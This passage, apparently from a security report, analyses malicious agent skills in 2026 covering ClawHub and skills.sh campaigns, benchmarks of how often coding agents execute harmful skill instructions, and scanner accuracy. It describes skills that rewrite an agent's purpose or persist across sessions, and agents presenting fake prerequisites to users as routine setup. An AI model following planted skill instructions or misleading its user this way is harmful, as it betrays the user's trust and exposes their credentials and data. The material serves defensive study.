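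ESET sells rival products, but its argument is sound and also applies to ESET's own Checker. Developers of weak scanners may have overestimated their work. Calling these developers benign seems fair unless there is evidence that one of them meant to mislead.

### The 703 malicious skills in MalSkillBench

Guo and colleagues collected 703 clearer examples of malice, all skills that people had published on ClawHub, in addition to the skills they generated for testing. Where possible, they recovered deleted skills from the history of the code repositories. Two researchers read the code and text of every skill before including it.

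Of the 703 skills, 609 deliver malware and 607 use a fake prerequisite. Only 33 steal credentials directly, 18 steal other data, and 15 try to gain higher privileges. About a third, 247 skills, target cryptocurrency owners. None of the cases ESET describes in its chapter resembles the dominant malware-delivery type, although its consumer guide mentions skills that download infostealers. ESET may have picked its cases because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to what most of its 3,000 malicious skills do.

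Two accounts published 569 of the 703 skills, or 81%. Some of this concentration probably comes from how Guo and colleagues searched. They started with skills that security companies and others had already reported, then looked for more by the same authors. This method would easily find a prolific attacker but tend to miss someone who published one unreported skill. The collection may therefore underrepresent quieter attacks, including those that work through instructions alone.

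Guo and colleagues conclude that most of the collection is the same supply-chain abuse that malicious software packages have carried out for years. The main difference is timing. A malicious package usually runs when someone installs or loads it, but a skill acts while the agent is working on a task, so the harmful step can look like part of the work. Reading the user's passwords can pass as signing in, and collecting private files as gathering background for the job. A skill can also influence the agent's plans and ask it to install further components, which an ordinary package can't do.

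Twelve of the 703 skills targeted the agent instead of the computer. One, supposedly for setting up new projects, changed the agent's settings so that every later session would fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Malware often persists by starting along with the computer, and this attack persisted in a similar way by starting along with the agent.

In another case, two skills were written to give the agent a new identity. They described it as an "Autonomous Digital Sovereign Agent", and a script replaced the agent's statement of purpose with one about serving a particular person and advancing something called Project Exodus. The new purpose included collecting other agents' instructions and spreading the project to them. Guo and colleagues describe what the files contain but don't say that any agent adopted this purpose, so the skills may have had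 no effect. If an agent did adopt it, the user's assistant would be working for somebody else on every task, including those unrelated to the skill.

### How often agents carry out harmful skills

Several groups measured in 2026 how often agents follow a harmful skill's instructions. Ning and colleagues prepared 879 attacks using 71 skills and tried them on eight combinations of agent program and model. They gave each agent an ordinary task, then scored the attack by checking the test computer for the intended damage rather than relying on the agent's account of what it did. In 687 attacks, the harm was meant to happen during the first task. In the other 192, the first task appeared to go normally but altered the skill, and the harm was meant to happen when the agent used the skill again for another task.

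| Agent program and model | Harm during the first task | Harm during a later task | Refusals, first-task attacks | Refusals, later-task attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 69.3% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 65.6% | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 45.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| OpenCode, Qwen-3.6 27B | 53.9% | 51.6% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 51.6% | 25.3% | 2.1% |
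| OpenCode, GLM-5.2 | 52.0% | 42.4% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 48.8% | 32.8% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 9.4% | 37.8% | 14.1% |

Delaying the harm made the attacks less successful but made agents much less likely to refuse. Sonnet 4.6 refused a quarter of the immediate attacks and almost none of the delayed ones, probably because it couldn't tell from either task alone what the skill was for. This supports ESET's concern about gradual changes.

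Some attacks failed because the agent never opened the harmful file, much as agents sometimes overlook useful skills. When Ning and colleagues counted only the runs in which Opus 4.7 used the file, the success rate of delayed attacks rose from 9.4% to 41.5%. An agent that gets better at finding and using skills could therefore become easier to attack.

In 48.1% of the successful immediate attacks, the agent also completed the user's task correctly, so users would often have had no reason to suspect anything. Rejecting a harmful skill can also keep an agent from completing its task, because the agent loses the useful parts of the skill. This partly explains why Opus 4.7 completed 61.4% of its tasks with clean skills but only 47.6% with harmful ones.

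These rates apply to skills that the researchers designed to succeed. They chose files that agents were likely to open, revised attacks that looked suspicious and discarded those that could not work. A poorly made malicious skill from a registry would probably succeed less often.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports lower attack success rates, from 15.5% for Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to 50.3% for Codex with GLM-5.1, over 155 attacks. When GLM-5.1 ran in Claude Code, only 33.5% of the attacks succeeded. A company therefore can't judge its risk from the model alone, because the program running the model evidently matters too.

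*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates of agents going along with harmful skills. Across 5,629 runs, Gemini CLI did so about 96% of the time and Qwen Code 72% to 74%. The agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 1.99% of runs. In most of the other runs where the attack failed, the agent overlooked the harmful step or mentioned it without committing to it.

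The study's design helps explain these numbers. Yang and colleagues told the agents to look through the available skills before starting, and let them act without approval, so no one had a chance to read a harmful command and stop it. They also counted an attack as successful if the agent only said it would run the command. These choices push the rates up. Yang and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound because they used a single simple disguise and real attackers could try cleverer ones. That may be true of the disguise, but it doesn't account for the other choices.

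The same models can be very good at resisting harmful text that reaches them in other ways. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all 140 handmade attacks delivered through a web browser, but that malicious skill files worked against both models.

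Many defences against prompt injection teach a model to ignore any instructions in web pages and emails. Schmotz and colleagues argue convincingly that a model can't ignore a skill's instructions in the same way, so it has to decide which of them are bad, and that often depends on facts about the user's situation that the skill doesn't contain.

Newer models may do better, but the tests of skills don't yet cover them. Anthropic reports that its later model Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Those tests covered users who ask for something harmful, whereas the victim of a malicious skill has usually asked for something harmless, such as an expense claim.

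## How malicious skills are published and spread

ESET revealed little about how the 3,000 malicious skills it found got into the registries. Other security companies traced particular campaigns in more detail during 2026, from the accounts that published the skills to the copies that remained after a takedown.

The first large campaign was on ClawHub. The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills on the registry around the start of February and found 341 malicious ones. An OpenClaw bot did much of the checking, and Koi researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. Koi attributed 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824, but Koi didn't say how many of the additional ones belonged to ClawHavoc.

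In August, the research group Zenity Labs exposed a campaign on skills.sh. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how an attacker cloned skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and later made the clones harmful. The attacker also imitated a second tool, Browser Use. By 2 August, the Paperclip clones had more than 1.7 million combined installs.

AIR Security reported a third campaign in late November and called it TrojanPony. The attacker had hidden malware in working copies of popular skills for Claude Code. AIR found the malicious files in 487 public GitHub repositories, according to Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026).

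The security company Acronis also published a report in November covering more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills that posed as useful tools. Help Net Security summarises the report in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*.

| Campaign | Found by | What they counted | What it delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc | Koi | 335 skills on ClawHub | An infostealer on Macs; a program that records keystrokes on Windows |
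| Paperclip clones | Zenity | Over 1.7 million installs on skills.sh | An infostealer aimed at software developers |
| TrojanPony | AIR Security | 487 repositories on GitHub | Windows malware that downloads an infostealer |
| OpenClaw skills | Acronis | Over 575 skills on ClawHub | Infostealers, cryptocurrency miners and other malware for Windows and Macs |

These counts are of skills, installs and repositories, so they don't show which campaign was largest. The first and last rows also overlap heavily.

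### Publishing under a plausible name

In February, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could upload a skill to ClawHub, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). The skills.sh registry links to skills in public repositories, so an attacker doesn't need to upload anything to it. Attackers could also take over abandoned repositories that a registry still links to.

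The people behind ClawHavoc chose names that users were likely to search for. Koi counted 111 skills that posed as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as helpers for YouTube and 17 as connections to Gmail and other Google services. Another 29 used ClawHub's own name or a misspelling of it, to catch people looking for the registry's official software. Many names differed only in a few random characters at the end. Unit 42 describes a publisher who put identical malicious content into most of their skills, and says the aim was to get as many installations as possible before anyone noticed. Deleting one copy leaves the others available, so a registry has to find them all.

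The later campaigns imitated particular products. Zenity traced the skills.sh clones to a GitHub account called karli-paperclip. On 2 July its owner created a GitHub organisation with nearly the same name as Paperclip's and copied the whole Paperclip project into it. Tamindir's *Sahte Claude Code Projeleri, Bilgisayarınıza Trojan Bulaştırabilir* reports that TrojanPony's publisher released altered versions of popular skills between 26 July and 1 August and presented some of them as improvements. An attacker could likewise publish a copy of the trip-expenses skill called "trip-expenses-improved", which would fill in claim forms as well as the original but have a name that suggests it is better.

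A handful of accounts published most of the malicious skills that researchers have found on ClawHub. According to Acronis figures in Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills*, thirteen accounts published 575 malicious skills. One account published 334 of them, another published 199, and the other eleven published 42 in total.

The first of the two large numbers is one less than Koi's total for ClawHavoc. The second equals the number of fake skills that the security company Bitdefender linked to a single user in February, according to Hackread's *17% of 3rd-Party Add-Ons for OpenClaw Used in Crypto Theft*. Acronis therefore seems to have counted mostly skills that other companies had already found. Its finding wasn't new in November, since SecurityWeek's *Hugging Face, ClawHub Abused for Malware Distribution* had covered it in May. It confirms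 the earlier discoveries but isn't evidence of a new wave of attacks at the end of the year.

Other counts show the same concentration. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that the security company Antiy had tied 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts by 5 February, including 677 to one account. Koi's count eleven days later was only 824, perhaps because the two companies treated repeated versions differently. Two accounts were responsible for 81% of the skills that Guo and colleagues collected, and a single actor for 54.1% of the malicious skills in another sample.

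One group may control several accounts. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) covered the same skills as Koi's report, and OpenSourceMalware researcher Paul McCarty pointed out that they all relied on the same attack servers. Shared servers are better evidence of a common operator than similar names or wording, which anyone can copy.

### Stars, installs and other signs of popularity

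Someone choosing between two similar skills may look at how many other people seem to trust them. GitHub users can star a repository to bookmark it or show approval, and the site lists repositories that are gaining attention. skills.sh shows install counts and has its own list of trending skills. Attackers obtained or faked all of these signs of trust.

Five of TrojanPony's fake skills appeared among GitHub's trending repositories, with 2,482 stars in total. One went from 175 stars to 567 in a week. Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* reports that AIR thinks the attacker very probably bought the stars. Software can become popular overnight, so a sudden rise doesn't prove a purchase, but stars are easy to fake. The security company Netskope found a campaign with fake OpenClaw repositories in which throwaway GitHub accounts did nothing but add stars and forks.

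A fork is a copy of a repository under another account. It normally suggests that another developer wants to build on the work, but automated accounts can inflate the number of forks. The attacker behind TrojanPony also spread the malware through a repository offering a fake PC version of the video game Grand Theft Auto VI, which 50 automated accounts forked within seven minutes.

An attacker can also make a skill look popular by adding it to a repository that already has many stars. AIR demonstrated this in an experiment that The Hacker News (2026) described in June. The company wrote a harmless fake skill for building web pages and submitted it to a repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and anyone who looked up the skill then saw the repository's star count next to it. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople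 and designers, who are less likely than programmers to read the files.

The skills.sh clones had high install counts while they were still harmless. On 5 July, three days after the attacker set up the imitation of Paperclip, one clone showed 2,264 installs. The clones were trending on the day they turned harmful, and again later in July. Zenity didn't establish how they gained installs so quickly. People may have mistaken them for the originals, but the counter doesn't distinguish between users, so the attacker could also have raised the count by installing the skills repeatedly.

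### From installation to harm

ClawHavoc relied on users to install the malware themselves. Its skills had professional-looking documentation that listed a fake prerequisite, and Mac users who followed the instructions got an infostealer called Atomic Stealer. Koi says it takes data including saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, documents and more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Criminals can rent Atomic Stealer for $500 to $1,000 a month, so whoever ran the campaign didn't have to write any malware.

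According to TrendAI, the enterprise business of the security company Trend Micro, the agent helped deceive its own user by presenting the skill's fake requirement as a normal setup step. In the version Trend Micro describes, a window then asked for the user's password. A person who would distrust such a request on an unfamiliar website may accept it from an assistant they use every day. Asking for human approval did not prevent the attack, because the user had only the agent's explanation of why the step was necessary.

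Agents can mislead their users even earlier, while looking for a skill. The security company Island studied a campaign that presented malicious GitHub repositories as skills or as MCP servers (programs that connect an agent to outside tools and data). In its tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all found repositories from the campaign without being given a link. An agent may then treat the attacker's description as genuine documentation and give its user the installation instructions. Island calls this AgentBaiting.

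Some malicious skills in Koi's audit needed no help from the user. Two of the six outside ClawHavoc worked as search tools for the prediction market Polymarket, but each search also gave an attacker remote control of the computer. A third posed as a weather tool and sent out OpenClaw's credentials file.

TrojanPony's skills also did what users expected. The original ponytail skill makes a coding agent write as little code as possible, and the fake did too. The fake ponytail ran its hidden Windows program during installation, while a fake of another skill, agents-council, ran it every time someone used the skill. The program installed malware called MopsStealer, which kept working after a restart and downloaded further components, including one that stole credentials.

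The skills.sh clones targeted developers. Zenity found that their infostealer searched more than 100 places for keys to cloud services, databases and code repositories. The malicious step was in a setup guide that the agent would normally open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, so someone who already had Paperclip running might have used a malicious clone without having anything stolen.

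Stolen credentials can also help an attacker publish more malware. The attacker behind TrojanPony used an access token stolen from a developer known as Akagi201 to add the malicious files to 20 of the developer's repositories, one of which had 3,300 stars. The attacker also set up those projects to send out their own secrets. The repositories' owners and stars were genuine, so checking the publisher's name would not have revealed the malware. It isn't clear how the attacker got the token, or whether a malicious skill was involved.

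### Changes after publication or installation

The Paperclip clones were exact copies of the legitimate skills when they appeared on skills.sh on 5 July. The attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository the next day and changed the skills themselves on 11 July, when they ranked eighth on the registry's trending list. Because skills.sh only links to the files, the attacker could change them on GitHub and keep the listing and its existing installs.

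Someone who installed a clone before 11 July received a harmless copy, and would have been at risk only after updating it or installing the software from the attacker's repository. People who installed the skill later had more reason to trust it because it looked popular, but they received the harmful version.

An attacker can also reach a skill's existing users if the skill relies on a web page. AIR's fake skill told the agent to follow setup instructions on a site that AIR controlled. The link first led to genuine documentation for a Google design tool. After people had installed it, AIR left the skill's files unchanged but replaced the page with instructions to run a small program. The program only sent AIR the user's email address.

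Criminals had used this approach months earlier. Unit 42 reports that some early malicious skills on ClawHub sent Mac users through public text-sharing pages, so the attackers could replace the malware without editing the skill. Some early skills posing as automatic updaters also set up a scheduled task that kept the attackers' connection open even after the user removed the skill.

### Takedowns

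Koi gave ClawHub the full list of malicious skills, and OpenClaw added a way for users to report suspicious ones. ClawHub eventually removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious. *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, by the security company Snyk, follows one skill that posed as ClawHub's official software. ClawHub removed it on 3 February, but Snyk then found a variant under a slightly different name that was still available and had nearly 100 installs.

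Unit 42 examined ClawHub from February to May, after the registry had started screening skills, and found five harmful skills that users could still download. One, omnicogg, delivered Atomic Stealer from the same server that the early campaigns used. The security company JFrog had publicly identified omnicogg in March, but it was still available in mid-May. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts that published them.

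The server behind the early campaigns outlasted most of the attackers' skills and was still active more than three months after researchers first publicly identified it. The two TradingView skills that Unit 42 found used ClawHavoc's method with a different server and infostealer. The same people may have switched servers, or others may have copied the method, which several companies had publicly described by then. Either way, removing the first wave of skills had not stopped the method from working.

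OpenSourceMalware similarly argues that ClawHub can do little to protect users when the malware is on outside websites, as it was for 37 malicious skills that one account published in a short time. ClawHub can still delete the skills that lead to those sites, but, as Snyk saw, an attacker can quickly publish another.

Vercel and GitHub acted much faster on the skills.sh clones, removing the skills, listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. But by then the skills had been harmful for about three weeks, and Zenity found them only because it was examining a large batch of skills before a conference talk.

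Security researchers caught the same attacker's malware more quickly on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. On 13 July, the attacker published a package there containing an infostealer that sent stolen data to the same destination, and researchers spotted it in under two hours. They caught a second package, published on 20 July, within one hour. This suggests that researchers were watching PyPI much more closely than skills.sh, though the comparison is imperfect because the packages contained the infostealer itself, while the skills told agents to fetch it from elsewhere.

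### Copies that outlive a takedown

Deleting a skill's listing from a registry doesn't remove the copies on users' computers. Zenity warned that people who had installed the clones would not be safe until they removed them by hand, TechRadar reports. Copied instructions may also remain in other repositories and on sites that collect skills from several sources.

TrendAI found 39 skills that made OpenClaw install a fake program. Most of them were also among Koi's 341. ClawHub had taken down all 39, but their code was still in its public GitHub repository, and TrendAI also found them on SkillsMP and skills.sh. The GitHub copy may be useful to researchers, but the copies on other registries are more dangerous because people go there to find skills to install.

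Of the 487 repositories in the TrojanPony total, 413 were forks of the fake skills that were still online on 26 November, including 125 forks of the fake ponytail. The account that published the fake skills is no longer on GitHub, but deleting an account doesn't delete other people's forks of its repositories. The other 74 repositories were the fake video game and its 50 copies, the 20 repositories that the attacker had broken into, and three fake AI applications.

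Some owners of the 413 forks may have copied a skill they liked without knowing what was in it. A fork that is hard to find may do no further harm, but a registry that links to GitHub can list it as if it were an ordinary skill. This happened with a copy of ponytail, which was on skills.sh on 26 November with three passed security audits. AIR saw it there again three days later. By then, almost four months had passed since the attacker published the original fake.

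### What install counts say about victims

Nobody has established how many people any of the four campaigns harmed. AIR's figure of 487 counts repositories, and the totals from Koi and Acronis count skills. The 1.7 million installs of the Paperclip clones come closest to a count of users, but they considerably overstate the number of users.

Zenity added up the counters of several related skills, and skills.sh counts every install, including repeats by the same person. Many of the clones were in one repository and referred to one another, so a user could easily have installed the whole family. Several of the individual counters were near 300,000. Six skills at a little under 300,000 each come to about 1.7 million, so the total may reflect fewer than 300,000 installations of a set of six. The number of people could be smaller still, since that figure would include repeat installs and any automated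 ones. Some people who installed the clones never reached the harmful step.

In its headline, TechRadar called the installs "downloads" and said that malicious skills were "hitting more victims than ever", although its article notes that the install count is not a count of unique users. Zenity says it doesn't know the number of victims.

AIR's experiment used a more direct measure than an install counter, which can't show whether an agent ever acted on a skill. It counted about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts, that had followed the changed instructions and sent back an email address. The figure comes from AIR alone, and the company announced it while launching its own skill marketplace. It also reflects a deliberate advertising campaign for one skill, so it is better evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve than of a malicious skill's usual reach.

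### How ESET's findings compare

ESET's work supports the other companies' findings about what malicious skills deliver. Its consumer guide mentions infostealers, as do the reports on all four campaigns. An ESET page on AI agent platform security also describes skills that installed a cryptocurrency miner and stole the keys people use to log in to remote computers. Acronis and Zenity found the same kinds of malware.

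ESET says a skill can look benign at first and turn out to be malicious two or more stages later. That fits the fake prerequisites on ClawHub and the setup guides in the skills.sh clones, where the skill was only the first step. It is weaker evidence that attackers alter skills after people have installed them. ESET warns that the video-rating and shopping skills could receive harmful updates, but it doesn't report that either author released one, and the evidence of an actual change comes from Zenity.

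ESET's *Threat Report H1 2026* doesn't provide independent evidence of the number of attackers, because it doesn't break down the 3,000 skills by publisher. It also doesn't show how many of the skills imitated another product's name or remained available after a takedown.

Those gaps affect how to interpret the 3,000 malicious skills. ESET's figures begin in March, a month after Koi exposed ClawHavoc. If ClawHub had deleted most of that campaign's skills by then, ESET would have missed them there but could still have found copies on other registries. If ESET counted near-identical skills separately, a single campaign the size of ClawHavoc could account for more than a tenth of the total. The 3,000 could have come from a few dozen accounts or many hundreds.

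## How skills are checked and where the checks fail

ClawHub and skills.sh both check the skills they list, but users have still been able to install malicious skills from both. Registries, companies and researchers use scanners, including ESET's Checker, that draw on four kinds of check: antivirus signatures and reputation, static rules, a language model that reads the skill's instructions, and running the skill in a sandbox.

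### What each kind of check reads

One harmful version of trip-expenses has a currency converter that steals passwords, and the other has an instruction to upload the receipts. The two versions would look different under each kind of check.

An antivirus check compares a skill's files with patterns from known malware, called signatures, and looks up the reputation of the web addresses it finds. VirusTotal, with its roughly 70 antivirus engines and reputation services, would catch the converter if security companies already knew the script or the server it contacts. It would probably miss the upload instruction, because that is an ordinary sentence. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) makes the same point about real attacks: conventional code and malware scanners often can't detect prompt injection in skills.

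Static rules check a skill's text and code for risky patterns without running anything. A rule might flag code that reads credentials, or software from an untrusted source, so it could catch the converter even if nobody had seen that script before. But a legitimate expense skill that logs in to an accounting service also reads a password, and the rule can't distinguish between them.

The number of warnings doesn't help much in telling malicious skills from harmless ones. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested 140 skills with a large public collection of malware rules for a tool called YARA. The rules raised an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one.

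A language model can consider what a skill is for, so it might notice that filling in a claim form doesn't require sending the receipts to a stranger. But it may also accept false claims written by the skill's author. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports on a health-briefing skill that was described as deleting temporary files only after the user confirmed. Skill Vetter, a scanner that has a language model inspect the whole skill, accepted this description and rated the skill normal. The skill's script contained no confirmation step, and it deleted the files without asking when Li and colleagues ran it.

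A sandbox run shows what a skill does. In the version that Truong-Le and colleagues built, an agent tries out the skill for up to five minutes with dummy data while the system records commands, file changes and network traffic. The agent skips dangerous steps but notes the skill's instructions to take them, which count as evidence. A run can miss harm that depends on a particular file, account or delay. Truong-Le and colleagues also ran each skill only once, and a second run might have produced different results.

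SkillSentry, which Li and colleagues developed, tries to create the conditions in which a skill would do harm. It first works out what the advertised task needs, which for trip-expenses would be the receipts, the spending categories and the claim form. It then searches the skill's files for anything that might go beyond those needs and designs a test for it. If the converter seemed to look for passwords, SkillSentry would plant a fake password file.

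The agent then does the same task four times, with and without the skill, and with and without the fake file. SkillSentry reports a violation only if the agent completes an action that the task doesn't require and that it takes only with the skill. If SkillSentry can't trigger the suspected behaviour, it reports the test as unresolved rather than calling the skill safe.

On a sample of 200 skills, SkillSentry took about two minutes per skill, while scanners without a language model took two to eight seconds. At SkillSentry's speed, checking the 67,453 skills on ClawHub at the end of May one at a time would take 93 days. A registry could check many at once, but it would still have to pay for nearly 13 billion tokens of language model input.

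### From submission to verdict on ClawHub

ClawHub began scanning every published skill with VirusTotal in February 2026, after the first malware campaigns. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* describes how the scanning originally worked. It included Code Insight, a VirusTotal feature that uses Google's Gemini model to analyse what a skill does. ClawHub automatically approved harmless skills, labelled suspicious ones with a warning and blocked malicious ones. It rescanned all active skills daily. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, called the scan "one layer" and said more would follow.

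By the end of May, the process had more steps. Koc and colleagues describe what happens between a submission and its appearance in the catalogue:

1. The publisher uploads a skill or links to its source.
2. Three scanners examine it. VirusTotal checks the files for known malware, a static scanner applies rules to the text and code, and SkillSpector, made by the chip company NVIDIA, assesses the instructions and the abilities the skill declares, partly with a language model.
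3. An automated reviewer called ClawScan receives the three results along with information about the skill's origin and any earlier moderation. It gives a single verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.
4. ClawHub produces a "skill card", a document that accompanies the skill.

Koc and colleagues also propose a digital signature as a last step, but ClawHub had not yet introduced one. None of the three scanners runs the skill. Koc and colleagues consider a sandbox run the most accurate source of evidence, but say it is expensive and difficult to do for a whole registry.

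ClawScan is a language model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts in the dataset that Koc and colleagues released, which covers 67,453 skills as they stood on 31 May. ClawScan rated 61.9% of them clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. On ClawHub, "suspicious" means that someone should review the skill before trusting it, often because its documentation is unclear or its powers are very broad.

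One suspicious skill controls Roku television devices, and its publisher is a known OpenClaw maintainer. It works as advertised, but it also accepts commands through channels that its documentation barely mentions. Koc and colleagues do not consider the skill malicious.

A malicious verdict from ClawScan doesn't always mean that a skill is malware. ClawScan gave that verdict to a browser automation skill that openly offers to get around websites' defences against bots. The person who installs the skill isn't its victim, as with the red-teaming skills that ESET blocked.

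### Why the scanners disagree

At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 of the skills, a little over half. All three flagged only 468, or 0.69% of all the skills, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner.

How often each scanner raises a flag explains much of the second figure. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and the static scanner 6.6%. SkillSpector therefore accounts for 91% of the flags that no other scanner shared. Even if it had also flagged every skill that the other two did, 74.5% of the flagged skills would still have had only one flag.

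Some of the disagreement between scanners is real. Koc and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of scanners, corrected for chance, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The best-matched pair scored 0.08.

The pattern becomes clearer when the flags are set against ClawScan's verdicts.

| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static scanner flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
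|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged three quarters of the suspicious skills but hardly any of the malicious ones, while VirusTotal flagged most of the malicious ones. Koc and colleagues attribute the difference to what each tool examines. Antivirus engines examine bundled files, where malware is found. SkillSpector examines the instructions and declared abilities, where excessive powers and poor disclosure show up. In the doctored copies of trip-expenses, VirusTotal might catch the converter, and SkillSpector might catch the upload instruction.

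That explanation is plausible but incomplete. If SkillSpector simply couldn't detect the malware, it should have flagged malicious skills about as often as clean ones, but it flagged 6.8% of the malicious skills and 32.7% of the clean ones. Attackers may write unusually bland instructions, but missing results may also contribute to the gap. SkillSpector returned no usable result for 1,247 skills, which Koc and colleagues counted as not flagged. If many of the 206 malicious skills were among them, the 6.8% would be a poor measure of how well SkillSpector detects malicious skills.

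A SkillSpector flag doesn't necessarily mean that a skill is malicious. One clean skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer got the maximum risk score of 100 because it uses the login from the user's existing session. It does so openly, and its users presumably want it to. Skills are also often meant to send data somewhere, and SkillSpector's warning about data leaving the computer was almost as common among clean skills (2.9%) as among suspicious ones (3.9%).

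None of these percentages measures accuracy, because the verdicts are automated too. ClawScan receives the scanners' results before it issues a verdict, so a scanner can match the verdict because ClawScan relied on that scanner's result. SkillSpector and ClawScan both use language models and may miss the same problems. Koc and colleagues warn against treating the verdicts as the truth and suggest that people review the disputed cases. Four of the researchers work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, though the results do not make the tool look good.

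### How accurate the scanners are

To measure a scanner's accuracy, researchers need skills already sorted into malicious and harmless. They then report recall, which is the share of malicious skills the scanner catches, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless skills it wrongly flags. Neither figure means much without the other, because a scanner that flags everything has perfect recall.

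Truong-Le and colleagues tested three public scanners and their own combined method on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. The combined method gives a language model the skill's content, the findings of static rules and the record of a sandbox run. They also tested the combined method with some of that evidence withheld.

| Method | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
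|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor (Microsoft's rules for software packages) | 26 | 17 |
| YARA rules | 73 | 49 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 68 | 40 |
| Combined method, skill content only | 54 | 21 |
| Combined method, content and static rules | 28 | 3 |
| Combined method, content and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| Combined method, all evidence | 68 | 5 |

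The scanner from the network equipment company Cisco caught 73 of the 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones. With a language model added, it caught fewer malicious skills and flagged more harmless ones. That model had only 8 billion parameters, while the combined method used one with 122 billion to reach its verdicts, so comparing the two systems doesn't show how much of the improvement came from combining evidence. The last four rows are more informative because the reasoning system is the same in each. In those rows, the sandbox record made the largest difference.

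When the model received static findings without a sandbox record, it caught only 28 malicious skills, about half as many as when it read the skill alone. The findings seem to have made it much less likely to label anything malicious.

One of the five false alarms was a skill called research-lookup, which has the user install a vendor's software from the web and sends an access key to the service it relies on. The system's report described the installation step as harmless and scored the sandbox evidence below the threshold for malware, but the final verdict was still malware, with a score of 92 out of 100.

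*MALICIOUS SKILLBENCH* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) reports almost the opposite result for Cisco's scanner, which caught 2.5% of malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of harmless ones. A buyer who read only one of the two papers would conclude that the scanner catches nearly everything or that it is close to useless.

Much of the difference comes from how each study set up the scanner. Truong-Le and colleagues treated a skill as malicious if the scanner raised a single alert of any severity. Wang and colleagues counted only alerts rated high or critical, which removes many false alarms along with many correct ones. They also gave the scanner only the main instruction text, so it never saw bundled scripts. The scanner looks mainly for dangerous code, so it can't do well under those conditions.

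The samples differed too. Wang and colleagues tested the scanners on 839 malicious skills from three sources. At least 720 of these must have come from SkillHarm, a set of attacks built by Ning and colleagues, who revised any that looked suspicious. The SkillHarm attacks were therefore harder to spot than the average fake prerequisite on ClawHub. Half of the malicious skills that Truong-Le and colleagues collected came from MalSkillBench and half from the security company Datadog.

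Li and colleagues' results show how much the sample matters even within one study. They ran Cisco's default scanner on three collections.

| Test of Cisco's scanner | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues, any alert counts | 91% | 55% |
| Wang and colleagues, only high or critical alerts count | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Li and colleagues, SkillTrustBench | 79.1% | 30.5% |
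| Li and colleagues, MalSkillBench | 44.7% | 13.1% |
| Li and colleagues, HarmfulSkillBench | 2.5% | No harmless skills in the collection |

SkillSentry did much better on the same collections. It caught 96.1% of the harmful skills in SkillTrustBench, 94.7% in MalSkillBench and 99.5% in HarmfulSkillBench, with false-positive rates of 4.2% and 2.3% on the two that contain harmless skills.

A good result on one collection of skills is evidently a poor guide to results on another. On MalSkillBench, Skill Vetter caught 98.7% of the malicious skills just by reading them, and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the harmless ones. On SkillTrustBench, the same version flagged almost half of the harmless skills.

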